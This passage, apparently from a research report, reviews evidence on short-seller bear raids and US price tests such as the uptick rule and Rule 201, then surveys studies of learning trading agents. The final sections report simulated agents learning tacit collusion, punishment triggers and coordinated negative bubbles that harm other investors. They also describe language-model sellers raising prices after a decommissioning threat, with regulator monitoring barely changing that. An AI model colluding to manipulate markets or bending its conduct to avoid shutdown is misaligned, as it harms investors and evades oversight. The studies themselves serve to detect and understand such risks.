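Accusations against short sellers multiplied after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Commentators blamed them for the collapse, and congressional leaders repeatedly asked the SEC to reconsider its rules. When Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, failed that September, officials at some of the large firms whose shares were plunging also blamed short sellers. A March 2009 Bloomberg headline, cited by Misra and colleagues, linked Lehman's fall to hints of fraud in naked short sales, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares. Naked short selling can leave buyers without their shares, but that problem is separate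 from the sale price, and the SEC has separate rules for it.

The SEC banned short sales in nearly 1,000 financial companies from 19 September to 8 October 2008. Cox later said that the agency had acted under intense pressure from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and that the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

In December 2008, the SEC's staff completed two studies of that September's trading. One compared long and short sellers during the volatile first weeks of September. When prices fell, long sellers exerted more selling pressure than short sellers. On average, short sales' share of volume was highest when prices were rising, though the staff noted that short selling might have peaked during some extreme falls.

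These findings are evidence against the idea that short sellers supplied most of the selling in the crisis. They are weaker evidence against bear raids, because a successful raid also ends with owners selling heavily. In the invented raid described earlier, the raider sold 100,000 shares and frightened owners sold 150,000, so a study of total volumes would have found that long sellers sold more. Averages across many stocks could also hide a brief burst of selling in one of them. And a study of September cannot show what happened to Bear Stearns in March.

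The staff's other study applied a hypothetical price test to 13 days of trades and quotes from the same month. The test would probably have restricted short sellers most when prices were fairly calm, and would have affected low-priced and active stocks most. The staff cautioned that traders would have placed different orders under a real test. Even so, the result weakened the case for a price test as protection in a crash.

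### The vote of 2010

In March 2009, four exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, asked the SEC for a bid-based test that would apply after a steep fall in a share's price. The SEC proposed several price tests in April. Its new chairman, Mary Schapiro, acknowledged that no "specific empirical evidence" linked the absence of the uptick rule to the market's volatility. The proposals drew more than 4,300 comment letters. According to the Congressional Research Service, an SEC official said two-thirds of the commenters expected the rule to strengthen investor confidence.

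On 24 February 2010 the SEC's commissioners adopted Rule 201 by three votes to two. The majority argued that the rule would keep short sellers from adding to a steep decline, let shareholders sell first and help restore confidence. The SEC said "confidence" meant trust in the fairness of markets, since it had no control over the economy.

The two dissenters, Kathleen Casey and Troy Paredes, saw little evidence that short sales had contributed to the crisis. They thought investor confidence was too elusive a basis for a rule, and that recent curbs on naked short selling had already reduced abuse. Sirri had presented the 2009 proposals partly as a way to "boost investor confidence". In the later article, Sirri writes that it was not at all typical of the agency to justify rules in such terms.

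Regulators can legitimately aim to raise investors' confidence, because people who fear raids may stay out of the market whether or not the raids are real. But a rule can reassure investors without stopping any manipulation, so the adoption of Rule 201 is poor evidence that regulators had found raids. Senators Ted Kaufman and Johnny Isakson, who supported the old rule, called Rule 201 a step forward but said it would help only in the worst cases. They preferred a price test that applied at all times.

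### When a raid pays

Economic theory gives better reasons than the historical record to take raids seriously. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) analyse a large trader that has to sell, such as a hedge fund whose lenders are demanding more collateral. Other traders sell at the same time and buy back afterwards. The price falls too far before it recovers, and the distressed trader gets less for its holdings.

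Suppose, as before, that every 1,000 shares move the price by one cent, and that a fund must sell 150,000 shares of a $50 stock. Alone, it pushes the price down to $48.50 and receives an average of $49.25 a share. If a predator first shorts 100,000 shares, taking the price to $49.00, the fund then pushes it to $47.50 and receives an average of $48.25. The predator buys back at an average of $48.00, and the price ends at $48.50, as it would have without her. Her $150,000 profit equals the drop in the fund's proceeds.

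Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show that a trader can profit from triggering another trader's crisis, which can then spread to other traders and markets. In principle, several predatory traders could target the same fund without communicating, because each only needs to know that the fund is in trouble.

A raid can also be profitable when nobody has to sell, if a lower share price harms the company. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) studies a trader who has no private information about a firm and sells its shares anyway. Managers and lenders use share prices to judge a firm's prospects, since other investors may know things they don't. If they mistake the trader's selling for bad news, they may cancel a worthwhile project, which lowers the company's actual value.

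Suppose the trader shorts 100,000 shares at an average of $49.50 and the price drops to $49.00. Alarmed by the drop, the board cancels a project worth $3 a share, and the price falls to $46.00. Buying back the shares lifts the price to $47.00, at an average cost of $46.50, and the trader earns $300,000. If the board had ignored the price, she would have broken even. In the full model, she would have lost money. Duke University's *Manipulative short-selling* (2025), a set of lecture slides on the theory, explains that the price always moves against an uninformed trader when it doesn't affect the company's decisions.

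The same strategy does not work with purchases. A trader who bought shares to push the price up might persuade the board to approve a bad project, but this would lower the value of the shares she now owned. Goldstein and Guembel conclude that trading without information is profitable only with sell orders, and they see this as a justification for restricting short sales in particular.

Their model also complicates Boehmer's objection to the Citigroup claim. A price should rebound after a raid that only forces others to sell, but it need not rebound if the raid has damaged the company. Misra and colleagues suggest that Prince's resignation may have been such damage. However, one would also expect a lasting fall after real losses of $8 billion or more, so the two explanations cannot be told apart from the price alone.

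Banks may be especially vulnerable to bear raids. In *Predatory Short Selling*, Brunnermeier and Oehmke model a bank whose short-term creditors limit how much it can borrow relative to its own capital. Aggressive short selling of its shares can lead the creditors to enforce that limit, which forces the bank to sell long-term investments at a loss. If the bank is close enough to the limit, the model has two stable outcomes. Either short sellers attack and the bank has to sell, or they leave it alone and it keeps its investments. The outcome depends largely on what each short seller expects the others to do, not only on the bank's condition.

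### Evidence that raiders acted together

The SEC's enforcement cases give firmer evidence of deliberate manipulation than the market-wide statistics do, though some rest on allegations. In a 1991 case, the SEC alleged that a sales representative had directed or induced customers to sell a stock short to depress its price. If so, one person coordinated the customers' selling. In a 1996 case against Tudor Investment Corporation, the SEC treated concentrated short sales of Dow stocks as a significant factor in a drop in the index. A firm that large may be able to push prices down without coordinating with others.

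Misra and colleagues described their paper as the first, outside court cases, to demonstrate a specific bear raid. If the addendum undermines that demonstration, then by their account no one had yet demonstrated one outside the courts, eight decades after the crash of 1929.

This doesn't mean that raids were rare. The uptick rule was in force for most of those decades and may have deterred some. Daily lending records also miss raids that begin and end within one day. Still, several participants at a 2006 SEC meeting on short selling thought manipulators pushed prices up far more often than down, by promoting a stock and then selling it.

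The evidence for coordination is weaker than the evidence for heavy selling. The 1937 inquiry found a few exchange members shorting the same stocks as prices fell. They may have been acting as a pool, coordinating tacitly, or reacting separately to the same news. Investigators can look for a pool's shared account or for messages between its members. Tacit coordination leaves neither, so investigators would have to infer from the orders whether each trader was counting on the others to sell.

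## What the restrictions did when they were measured

Economists have found it easier to measure how price tests change ordinary trading than to find the raids that prompted them. They have had three good opportunities to measure the effects: the introduction of the tests in the 1930s, the trial that suspended them for some stocks in 2005, and the thousands of times that shares have triggered Rule 201 since 2011. The tests made short sellers a little less active and much more patient, but it is less clear whether they also held prices up.

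### The first price tests

Jones collected daily prices, trading volumes and closing quotes for the 30 companies in the Dow around each new restriction. After the New York exchange barred short sales below the last price in October 1931, the average spread between the best bid and the best offer narrowed from 32.3 cents to 26.2 cents. It narrowed again, from 0.70% of the share price to 0.63%, when the uptick rule took effect in February 1938. A narrower spread makes trading cheaper for anyone who buys at the offer or sells at the bid.

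Not every restriction on short selling had this effect. The consent rule of April 1932 made shares expensive to borrow, which probably drove some short sellers away, and the average spread widened from 19.8 cents to 22.9 cents. A price test let short sellers keep trading but often stopped them from selling to existing bidders, so they had to post offers and wait for buyers.

*It's SHO Time!* (Diether, Lee and Werner, 2007) illustrates this with a share that has a best bid of $30.00 and a best offer of $30.05, and that last traded at $30.00 after a fall. A short seller who would have sold to the bidder at $30.00 has to offer her shares at $30.01 instead, which narrows the spread from five cents to one.

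Short interest dropped by 16.3% on the first day of the 1931 rule, so the rule clearly reduced short selling, at least at first. The evidence that the 1938 uptick rule did the same is weaker, because the 8.6% fall in short interest between the monthly counts before and after it was within the usual variation. Jones found no reliable change in volatility, the size of price swings, after either rule.

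Share prices rose on average when new restrictions were introduced or announced. The Dow gained 14.9% on the day of the 1931 rule and 3.5% when the exchange announced the consent rule, and barely moved when the SEC announced the uptick rule. Jones calculates that three days picked at random would average a gain that large less than once in a thousand tries. But the result depends heavily on 6 October 1931. Without that day, the average gain would be 1.7%, which is less than the 1.9% standard deviation of the index's daily moves at the time.

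The Dow also rose 3.4% on the day the uptick rule took effect, although traders had known about it for two weeks. Jones suggests that optimists could set prices only once the rule restricted short sellers. If so, it is odd that the most heavily shorted stocks gained no more than the others, just as in 1931.

In *Shorting restrictions, liquidity, and returns*, Jones (2006) warned against applying these results to modern markets. Short sellers in the 1930s faced much larger ticks and had few ways around a price test, whereas today they can use put options, swaps or trades abroad.

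### The trial of 2005 to 2007

The restrictions of the 1930s applied to all of an exchange's stocks, so nobody could compare restricted stocks with unrestricted ones. The SEC designed its trial to allow that comparison. It took the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US companies, sorted the stocks by exchange and trading volume, and picked every third one. From 2 May 2005, these pilot stocks traded without a price test, while the rest kept theirs as controls. The selection had nothing to do with the companies' prospects, so any differences between the two groups probably came from the price test.

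Diether and colleagues followed 824 pilot stocks and 1,661 control stocks for three months before and three months after the price tests were lifted. For each measure, they subtracted the change in the control stocks from the change in the pilot stocks, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. Short sales had made up 24.9% of trading in the pilot stocks listed in New York and 36.6% in those on Nasdaq. Lifting the tests raised these percentages by 1.81 and 1.59 points relative to the control stocks. The uptick rule had therefore kept short sales' share of trading in the New York stocks about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

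The rule had a bigger effect on where short sellers placed their orders. Before the trial, the average New York pilot stock had 12,147 shares waiting at the best offer and 9,182 at the best bid, because the rule kept short sellers queuing on the offer side. Once the rule was lifted, the imbalance disappeared in the pilot stocks but persisted in the control stocks. Spreads in the pilot stocks widened by about a fifth of a cent relative to the controls. The effects on Nasdaq were smaller, as one would expect given that its bid test was easier to satisfy and two venues that handled over 40% of trading in Nasdaq stocks did not enforce it.

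The prices of New York pilot stocks also became more volatile from trade to trade and over five and 15 minutes. Over 30 minutes or a whole day, the researchers found no difference between the groups. Rises and falls from one trade to the next both became larger, whereas short sellers who had started to push prices down should mainly have made the falls larger. Small companies were a partial exception, because on six of seven measures, daily volatility increased more among the smallest fifth of New York stocks than among the largest fifth.

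Short interest rose by similar amounts in both groups. The tests seem to have discouraged brief short sales more than positions held for weeks. But monthly counts of short interest would miss a raider who bought the shares back the same day.

The SEC's own *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007) reached similar conclusions. It found more short selling in the pilot stocks but no difference in short interest, and no sign that the restrictions had pushed short sellers into options. On the trial's first day, exchange-listed control stocks outperformed pilot stocks by about 0.24 percentage points, or 12 cents on a $50 share. Nasdaq stocks showed no gap, and over six months the two groups had similar returns.

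Diether and colleagues found no significant effect on returns, but this does not contradict the 24 basis points. They averaged daily returns over the five days around the start of the trial, which would reduce a one-day gap of 24 basis points to an average of less than five basis points a day.

### Looking for raids in the trial's prices

The SEC's economists also looked for signs of manipulation. If the price tests had been preventing raids, the pilot stocks should have shown more extreme falls, and more falls that soon reversed. They found no increase in extreme falls relative to extreme rises over five minutes, 30 minutes or a day. Sharp price moves reversed within five minutes more often in the pilot stocks, but this was as true of rises as of falls. Over 30 minutes the difference disappeared.

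No other study of the tests came as close to testing for bear raids. But a search for quick reversals could miss a raid that took hours or days, and the alleged raid on Citigroup took nearly a week. The search would also miss a raid if damage to the company kept the price from recovering. The trial also took place in calm years, as the New York exchange had complained.

Bar-Yam, Harmon and colleagues (2010), at the New England Complex Systems Institute, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the trial. In *Regulation of short selling*, they argued that the trial data predicted a market crash if the SEC repealed the uptick rule. They presented their report at the SEC two days before the vote on Rule 201. They also argued that basing a price test on the bid would weaken it slightly, and that applying it only after a large price fall would make it much less effective. In their view, one-cent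 ticks had also weakened the tests, but regulators could compensate by requiring short sales to be priced further above the last price or the bid.

The claims about weaker tests fit how the rules work. The data do not support the prediction of a crash, because the differences between the pilot and control stocks were small and mostly disappeared within half an hour. The crash that followed the repeal is also weak evidence for the prediction, because a credit crisis was starting at the same time.

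Still, the trial could have missed an effect on the market as a whole. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020) point out that standard methods assume a treatment leaves the control group unaffected. But a fund that shorts whole baskets of stocks might do so more often once a third of each basket is unrestricted. It would then short more control stocks too, and comparing the two groups would understate the effect. The trial also could not show what would happen when every stock lost its price test at once.

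Researchers have since used the trial to study many indirect outcomes. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2023) reassessed this work and found that choices about the sample and the statistical model can produce significant results even when no economic mechanism causes them. The findings about spreads and waiting orders are more reliable, because the uptick rule directly controlled the prices at which short sellers could place their orders.

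### Shares that just crossed the 10% line

Rule 201 is harder to study than the uptick rule because it restricts only shares that have already fallen steeply. These shares often rebound or keep falling for reasons unrelated to short selling, so comparing them with ordinary shares would be misleading. In *Are Short-selling Restrictions Effective?* (2023), Barardehi, Bird and colleagues instead compared restricted shares with shares that had fallen almost as far.

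Economists can estimate the restriction's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares shares that just triggered the rule with shares that just missed it. For example, two shares might drop sharply around noon on the same day, one to 10.0% below its previous close and the other to 9.9% below. Only the first triggers the rule, and it is restricted until the end of the next day. Which side of the threshold a share ends up on is largely luck, so if the restricted and unrestricted shares behave differently on average across many such pairs, the restriction is the likely cause.

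Few shares stop falling that close to the line, so the researchers used all falls between 8% and 12%. They fitted a separate trend on each side of 10% and measured the jump between the two trends at that point. They compared shares only within the same date and the same 65-minute part of the day. Their sample runs from March 2011 to March 2013 and includes 2,387 stocks that came near the threshold, many of them more than once. The table gives the estimated effects of the restriction.

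| Measure | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|
| Short sales as a share of off-exchange trading | 8% lower |
| Share of trading in which a seller accepted a waiting bid | 5% lower |
| Shares waiting at the best offer | 11% higher |
| Shares waiting at the best bid | No clear change |
| Spread between best bid and best offer | 6% lower |
| Volatility | 9% lower |
| Return per day | 35 basis points higher |

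The 8% drop is relative, so it would take short sales from, say, 38% of trading to 35%. It covers only off-exchange trades, because the researchers had no short-sale records for the rest. The other figures cover the whole market and suggest that some short sellers stopped selling to waiting bidders and posted offers instead, as in the 1930s.

On a $45 share, 35 basis points is about 16 cents. The average restriction lasted 1.64 trading days, so the total gain was about 57 basis points, or 26 cents.

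Near the threshold, the median time between a trade at a lower price and the next trade at a higher one was 58 seconds, and the average was 222 seconds. Barardehi and colleagues use these times as a rough guide to how long a short seller's offer might go unfilled. A delay of a few minutes matters little to an investor who plans to stay short for a month, but it could matter a lot to a raider who wants to start a panic before buyers arrive.

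The comparison would be unreliable if traders could control whether a share's fall reached 10%. Short sellers might stop at 9.9% to avoid the restriction, or owners might sell to push the fall past 10% and gain its protection. Either would leave an unusual number of shares bunched on one side of the threshold. The researchers ran two statistical tests for bunching and found none, so traders were not steering prices around the threshold on a noticeable scale, at least in 2011 to 2013. The tests would miss a handful of attempts among thousands of falls, or attempts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

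The researchers also repeated the analysis at thresholds of 5%, 6%, 14% and 15%, where no rule takes effect, and found no significant gain in returns at any of them. When they excluded the worst tenth of market days, the estimated gain rose by about half. This may mean that Rule 201 supported prices less when the whole market was falling, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

### Whether the gain lasted

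Barardehi and colleagues found no significant reversal after the restrictions ended, and concluded that Rule 201 had prevented some selling pressure instead of merely delaying it. This conclusion is less secure than the initial gain, because a lasting price gap between restricted and unrestricted shares is puzzling under either of two explanations. If short sellers had pushed the unrestricted shares below their value, those shares should later have recovered and closed the gap. If the rule had propped up the restricted shares, their prices should later have fallen, which would also have closed it.

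The data may be too noisy to show the gap closing. The paper's estimates for the nine trading days after the first full day add up to a loss of about 10 basis points. If the errors on different days are independent, the margin of error on that total is about 60 basis points, which is too wide to rule out a complete reversal of the 57-point gain.

Alternatively, a steeper fall may have done lasting damage to the unrestricted companies, as in Goldstein and Guembel's model of the board that cancels a good project. But few boards seem likely to react to such a small difference in price over a day or two.

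### Why an earlier study found no benefit

Jain, Jain and McInish (2010), in *Short-Selling*, concluded that Rule 201 had no benefits to offset its compliance costs. They compared trading before and after the rule in a sample of about 4,161 stocks a day. Even before the SEC adopted the rule, short sales made up a smaller share of trading on days when a stock fell 10%, by 2.4 percentage points, than on the day before. They took this to mean that the rule addressed a problem that did not exist. They also found that stocks recovered better from their lows without the rule.

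The main weakness of this study is its timing. Rule 201 formally took effect on 10 May 2010, but trading venues did not have to comply until 28 February 2011. The sample ends on 28 October 2010, when many venues may not yet have enforced the rule. The researchers also faulted the rule for failing to prevent the flash crash, a sudden plunge and rebound in US share prices on 6 May 2010, four days before the rule took effect.

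Stocks may also have recovered faster in one period than another because the whole market was doing better. Barardehi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing shares on the same day. They also cite the 2012 version of the Jain study as evidence that short selling drops in the minutes after a share crosses the threshold.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because short sellers may trade less on bad days anyway and even less when a rule restricts them. Jain and colleagues also simulated short-sale orders that complied with Rule 201, using the 2008 crisis as the setting, and found that up to 83% would have executed within five minutes. This is consistent with the short waits that Barardehi and colleagues measured.

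Results from other studies of Rule 201 are mixed. According to Barardehi and colleagues, Florindo, Penalva and Tapia found some evidence in 2022 of higher returns on the day after a restriction began, while Halmrast, in a 2015 thesis, found little sign of a recovery in the first few minutes.

Rule 201 seems to have affected prices more than the uptick rule did in the SEC's trial. This may be partly because the trial measured the uptick rule mostly in calm markets, whereas Rule 201 takes effect only after a steep fall and then blocks more short sales to waiting bidders. Barardehi and colleagues suggest another reason. The threat of short selling can discourage managers from misreporting, so permanently easing a restriction might improve how companies behave and offset any drop in their share prices. Rule 201's restrictions last only a day or two, which is too brief to change managers' behavior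 in this way.

### Ordinary short sellers and raiders

All these results are averages over everyone who sold short, including market makers, hedgers and investors who thought a share was overpriced. The researchers did not know who placed each order or whether several traders were working together, and they did not measure what a raider would have earned.

Rule 201 could stop every raid without a detectable change in average returns. Suppose that raiders target one in every 1,000 shares that fall by about 10%, and that each raid would take another 5% off the price. Stopping every raid would then raise the average return of restricted shares by half a basis point, which is too small to detect when the margin of error on the estimate of 35 basis points a day is about 21 basis points. A complete failure would be just as hard to detect, because short selling could fall by 8% even if only hedgers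 delayed their short sales and raiders carried on as before.

The 8% also should not be applied directly to a raid, because it is an average and a particular raider might respond differently. In the invented raid described earlier, a raider who sold 92,000 shares instead of 100,000 would still make $138,000 if the followers sold as much as before. But a raider who depended on speed might give up altogether, while another might post offers just above the bid and still sell all 100,000.

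Barardehi and colleagues could also miss raids because they measure what happens after a share has fallen by about 10%, when a raid may already be over. A raider who stopped at 9.9% would not trigger the rule, and they would count the target as unrestricted.

In a 2009 study cited by Jain and colleagues, Shkilko, Van Ness and Van Ness looked more directly at the pressure short sellers put on prices. They examined steep falls that reversed within the day, including some on days without news. Short sellers were unusually active early in these falls, and prices recovered 90% to 110% of the initial drop by the end of the day. A successful one-day raid would produce this pattern, but so would short sellers who had honestly misjudged what a share was worth. Jain and colleagues did not see the same early burst of short selling in the shares that Rule 201 covers.

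The data on Rule 201 are also more than 13 years old. They describe traders who had to adapt existing strategies to a new rule, whereas a learning agent trained under Rule 201 would develop its strategy around the restriction from the start.

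## How trading agents learn to coordinate without communicating

A learning agent starts with no strategy, and the agents in most of the studies below cannot send each other messages. Any coordination has to come from how each agent changes its behaviour in response to its own results.

### One step of Q-learning

Many of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, the agent's estimate of what that action is worth in that situation. After every action, the agent updates one cell by blending the old estimate with the latest result:

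new estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × result

In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) has agents choose between doing nothing and attacking a currency peg, which is a fixed exchange rate that a government defends. An attack costs 18, the learning rate is 0.01, and each agent's estimate of the payoff from either action starts at 100. If an agent's first attack fails, its payoff is −18, and its estimate for attacking becomes 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−18) = 98.82. If the attack succeeds and the collapse of the peg is worth 50, the payoff is 32 and the new estimate is 99.32. The estimate falls either way because Yang started it too high so that the agents would try both actions.

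Early on, the agents mostly choose at random. The chance of a random choice falls to 37% after 100,000 rounds and to less than 1% after 500,000. When an agent doesn't choose at random, it takes the action with the higher estimate.

Yang's agents learn only from the immediate payoff. To learn a strategy that takes several trades, an agent must also count the value of the situation each trade leads to. Suppose selling short costs an agent $100 now but leads to a situation it values at $1,000, and it counts next round's money at 95%. The agent then values the trade at −$100 + $950, or $850. If its old estimate was $400, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the estimate 1% of the way to $850, which makes it $404.50. An agent can therefore learn to favour a first trade that loses money, as a bear raid may require.

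The table has no entry for what another agent intends. Other agents affect it only through prices and profits.

### Informed agents that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such agents know what an asset is worth. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to its value, and long-term investors, who respond to the price but ignore information about value. A market maker sets the price.

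The invented market from earlier sections shows why these agents might profit from colluding. Suppose a share priced at $50 is worth $47, and only two agents have this information. Every 1,000 shares sold still lower the price by one cent, but all orders in a round now trade at the same final price. The agents later buy the shares back at $47.

| Shares sold short by agents A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
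|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 each | $48.00 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 75,000 each | $48.50 | $112,500 | $112,500 |
| 112,500 by A, 75,000 by B | $48.125 | $126,563 | $84,375 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own order. If both sell less, as in the second row, they get a better price and earn an eighth more, which is the most they can earn together. But each then has an incentive to sell more while the other holds back, as A does in the third row.

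Collusion of this kind is almost the reverse of a bear raid. The agents sell fewer shares short than competing agents would, so the price stays further above $47. Other investors lose because they trade at a less accurate price, and a rule that discourages short selling would not help them.

The simulated agents learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a later overview of this research, Goldstein reports that this happened when there was little noise trading and, for different reasons, when there was a lot, but not in between.

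### Low noise: punishment set off by the price

The agents cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the last price. In the invented market, each could follow a price-trigger strategy, selling 75,000 shares as long as the last price was close to the $48.50 it expected, and otherwise selling 100,000 for a few rounds. Cheating once gains A about $14,000, but each round of competition that follows costs it $12,500 compared with colluding. Two such rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable if A values later profits nearly as much as current ones.

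A's cheating moved the price by 37.5 cents. If noise traders usually move it by five cents, B can tell that something else moved it. If they usually move it by a dollar, B cannot distinguish cheating from chance, and the two agents would often punish each other when neither had cheated.

Dou and colleagues proved that perfectly rational traders cannot use price triggers to sustain collusion when noise is high or when prices follow value closely. Under those conditions, the traders cannot have both prices that reveal cheating and trades with little price impact. They need the first to enforce the collusion and the second to keep the extra profit.

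When noise was low and prices followed value only loosely, the Q-learning agents learned what looked like a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously until the price moved well away from its usual level, then traded aggressively, which lowered everyone's profits. Each agent's table recorded only the previous round's price and the asset's value. Agents that gave more weight to future profits colluded more, as one would expect if the threat of punishment deterred them from trading aggressively. The long-term investors bore most of the losses.

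### High noise: a shared learning bias

In noisier markets the agents did not learn to punish. They became cautious because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose a large order earns $12,000 on average and a small one earns $10,000, and an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has estimated both correctly. One large order then coincides with unfavourable noise trading and loses $38,000. The agent's estimate for large orders drops to 0.9 × $12,000 − 0.1 × $38,000, or $7,000, so it switches to small ones. If it has nearly stopped exploring, it may never correct the estimate.

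A lucky gain of $62,000 would have raised the estimate to $17,000. The agent would then have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back towards $12,000. After bad luck, the agent stops placing large orders, so its estimate stays too low. Since large orders have more variable results, the agents abandon them too often, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. When every agent has this bias, they all sell less, and each benefits because the others do.

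Goldstein and his co-authors call this bias "artificial stupidity" and the price triggers "artificial intelligence". More noise strengthens the bias but weakens the triggers. The weight agents give to future profits hardly affects the bias. Noise traders, rather than long-term investors, bear most of the losses.

In a simulation by Dou and colleagues, all the agents used the same algorithm with the same settings. This made both kinds of collusion easier, though the researchers say it was not strictly necessary. Real firms' agents might become similar if the firms build them on the same commercial models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents trained on similar data may share their errors.

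Dou and colleagues also argue that no firm would want a better algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This is unconvincing, since the same argument would imply that nobody ever cheats on a cartel. A firm that upgraded first would earn more until the others caught up.

### Agents that plan a negative bubble

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second paper by the same three economists, describes something much closer to a bear raid. Its agents have planning modules that anticipate how an action now will change the situation later, according to an abstract for a March 2026 seminar (Dou, 2026). Goldstein calls the earlier agents "reactive" by comparison.

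The simulated market now contains positive-feedback investors, who follow price trends, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited money. If their money were unlimited, the arbitrageurs would buy a share as soon as it became too cheap, which would keep its price close to its value.

According to Goldstein, after good news the agents buy together and push the price above the asset's new value, which draws in the positive-feedback investors. The agents then sell together at a profit as the price returns to that value. In a negative bubble, they sell aggressively until the price is below value, other investors sell too, and the agents buy back at a low price.

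Unlike the raider in the earlier examples, who knew nothing special about the share, these agents start with accurate information, so after bad news their first short sales would look like those of any well-informed short seller. Only their later sales, which take the price below the share's true value, are clearly harmful, and an observer would have to know that value to tell when the harmful sales begin.

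Dou names two obstacles to this kind of coordination. One is that each agent can earn more by leaving early. Suppose two agents have each shorted 50,000 shares of a $50 stock at an average of $49.50, and followers have then driven the price down to $47.50. If the agents buy back together, they pay $48.00 on average and earn $75,000 each. If one buys back just before the other, it pays $47.75 on average and earns $87,500, while the other earns $62,500. Each therefore has an incentive to buy back slightly before the other, so a plan to wait until the followers have finished selling can fail. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because the agents would agree to it at the start but have an incentive to abandon it later.

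The other obstacle is weak punishment. If one agent buys back at $49.00, before any followers have sold, it makes $12,500 and the price rises to $49.50. The other agent loses $12,500 when it closes its own position, and by then the price is back at $50.00. No large price distortion remains for the second agent to reverse, so it has little means of hurting the first.

In the simulations, the agents overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". The name suggests a chain of triggers, with the price at each stage determining whether an agent continues. In the invented raid, an agent might keep selling only if the price had reached $49.50 on schedule, hold its position only while the price kept falling, and buy back at once if the price rose too soon. If one agent left early, the other would exit too, and the rest of the raid would be less profitable. This chain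 is only an illustration, but Goldstein confirms that the learned mechanism resembles the first paper's price triggers and is more complicated.

The agents settled on these strategies when feedback trading was strong. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a raider's whole profit came from other people's selling. One limit of the result is that positive-feedback investors are assumed to chase prices. Real investors who repeatedly lost money to the same pattern might stop following it, or start buying when others sold.

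### Attacks that need no punishment

Agents don't always need threats to coordinate. In Yang's currency-peg game, there are two agents, and in the range that matters most, an attack succeeds only if both join. Each agent therefore does best by doing what the other does. Attacking together and staying out together are both stable outcomes, and theory alone does not determine which will occur.

Yang ran 1,000 simulations for each value of the prize, which is what a successful attacker receives before paying the cost of 18. The agents almost always learned to attack when the prize was well above 36, and rarely did when it was below 36. An agent that expects its partner to attack half the time breaks even at 36, because half of 36 is 18. Yang's agents behaved as if they had this expectation, although they had none. They also kept no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been punishing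 each other.

People coordinate less well. In a comparable laboratory experiment by Kim and Palfrey, which Yang cites, paired participants chose the same action in only about 60% of games, and both chose to attack in about 12%.

A bear raid that needs two raiders has the same structure. In the first section's example, followers sold only after the price had dropped a full dollar, which neither agent could achieve alone. Yang's result suggests that learning agents could find such a joint raid if the reward were large enough. It also suggests that each extra dollar of cost would raise the reward needed by two dollars, because the threshold is twice the cost of attacking.

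The result depends on how the agents learn. Increasing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the threshold to about 40. When the agents stopped exploring very early, they rarely attacked, because they settled on the safe action before learning that a joint attack could be profitable.

In other versions of the game, the agents saw only imprecise signals of the prize. When the signals were poor, they attacked more readily than people do but less readily than theory predicts for rational players. Yang also showed them random numbers unrelated to the prize. The agents sometimes used these numbers to decide when to attack, so even a meaningless public signal can help agents coordinate.

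### Two agents with shares to sell

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both. The pair would do best if each agent sold ten units at every step, but each had an incentive to sell early, before the other pushed the price down.

These agents used neural networks instead of a table, and remembered past prices and their own trades within each round. They could not see each other's orders. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly than competitors would, which got them better prices. Full cooperation would have got them better prices still.

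The researchers then tested whether punishment kept the agents in line:

1. They trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the learned selling schedule, to find a profitable way to cheat.
2. They returned to the original pairs and forced one agent to make the cheater's first trade.
3. They let both agents trade freely from the second step on, and compared the results with a version in which the other agent did not react.

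The other agent sold faster in steps two to five, while the cheater still had units left to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, this cost the cheater more than it had gained by cheating. On average, punishing the cheater cost the other agent almost nothing.

This result is strong evidence that these agents enforced their cooperation, but the market was unusually quiet because the researchers set random price movements almost to zero. The other agent's extra sales came to a few hundredths of a unit per step, which would move a $50 share by roughly a fortieth of a cent. That is far less than one tick, and nobody could distinguish it from ordinary trading in a real market. The agents cooperated by selling slowly, so prices fell faster when cooperation broke down.

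### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models can talk to each other, so researchers can measure how much communication adds to their coordination. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models. Sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Each session lasted 30 rounds.

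When the sellers could message each other, the average trade price was $90.52. Without messages it was $87.71, below the competitive price. The sellers' written reasoning showed some interest in cooperating even without messages, but this did not raise their prices. A note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins had a much larger effect than messaging, raising the average price to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the messages barely lowered that price.

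The main model was GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best, so the weak result without messages may not hold for newer agents. Studies in which language models set shop prices have found more tacit coordination. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers searched the agents' written plans for worries about price wars, then reset the agents with such worries added to their plans. Prices rose, so the plans at least partly influenced them.

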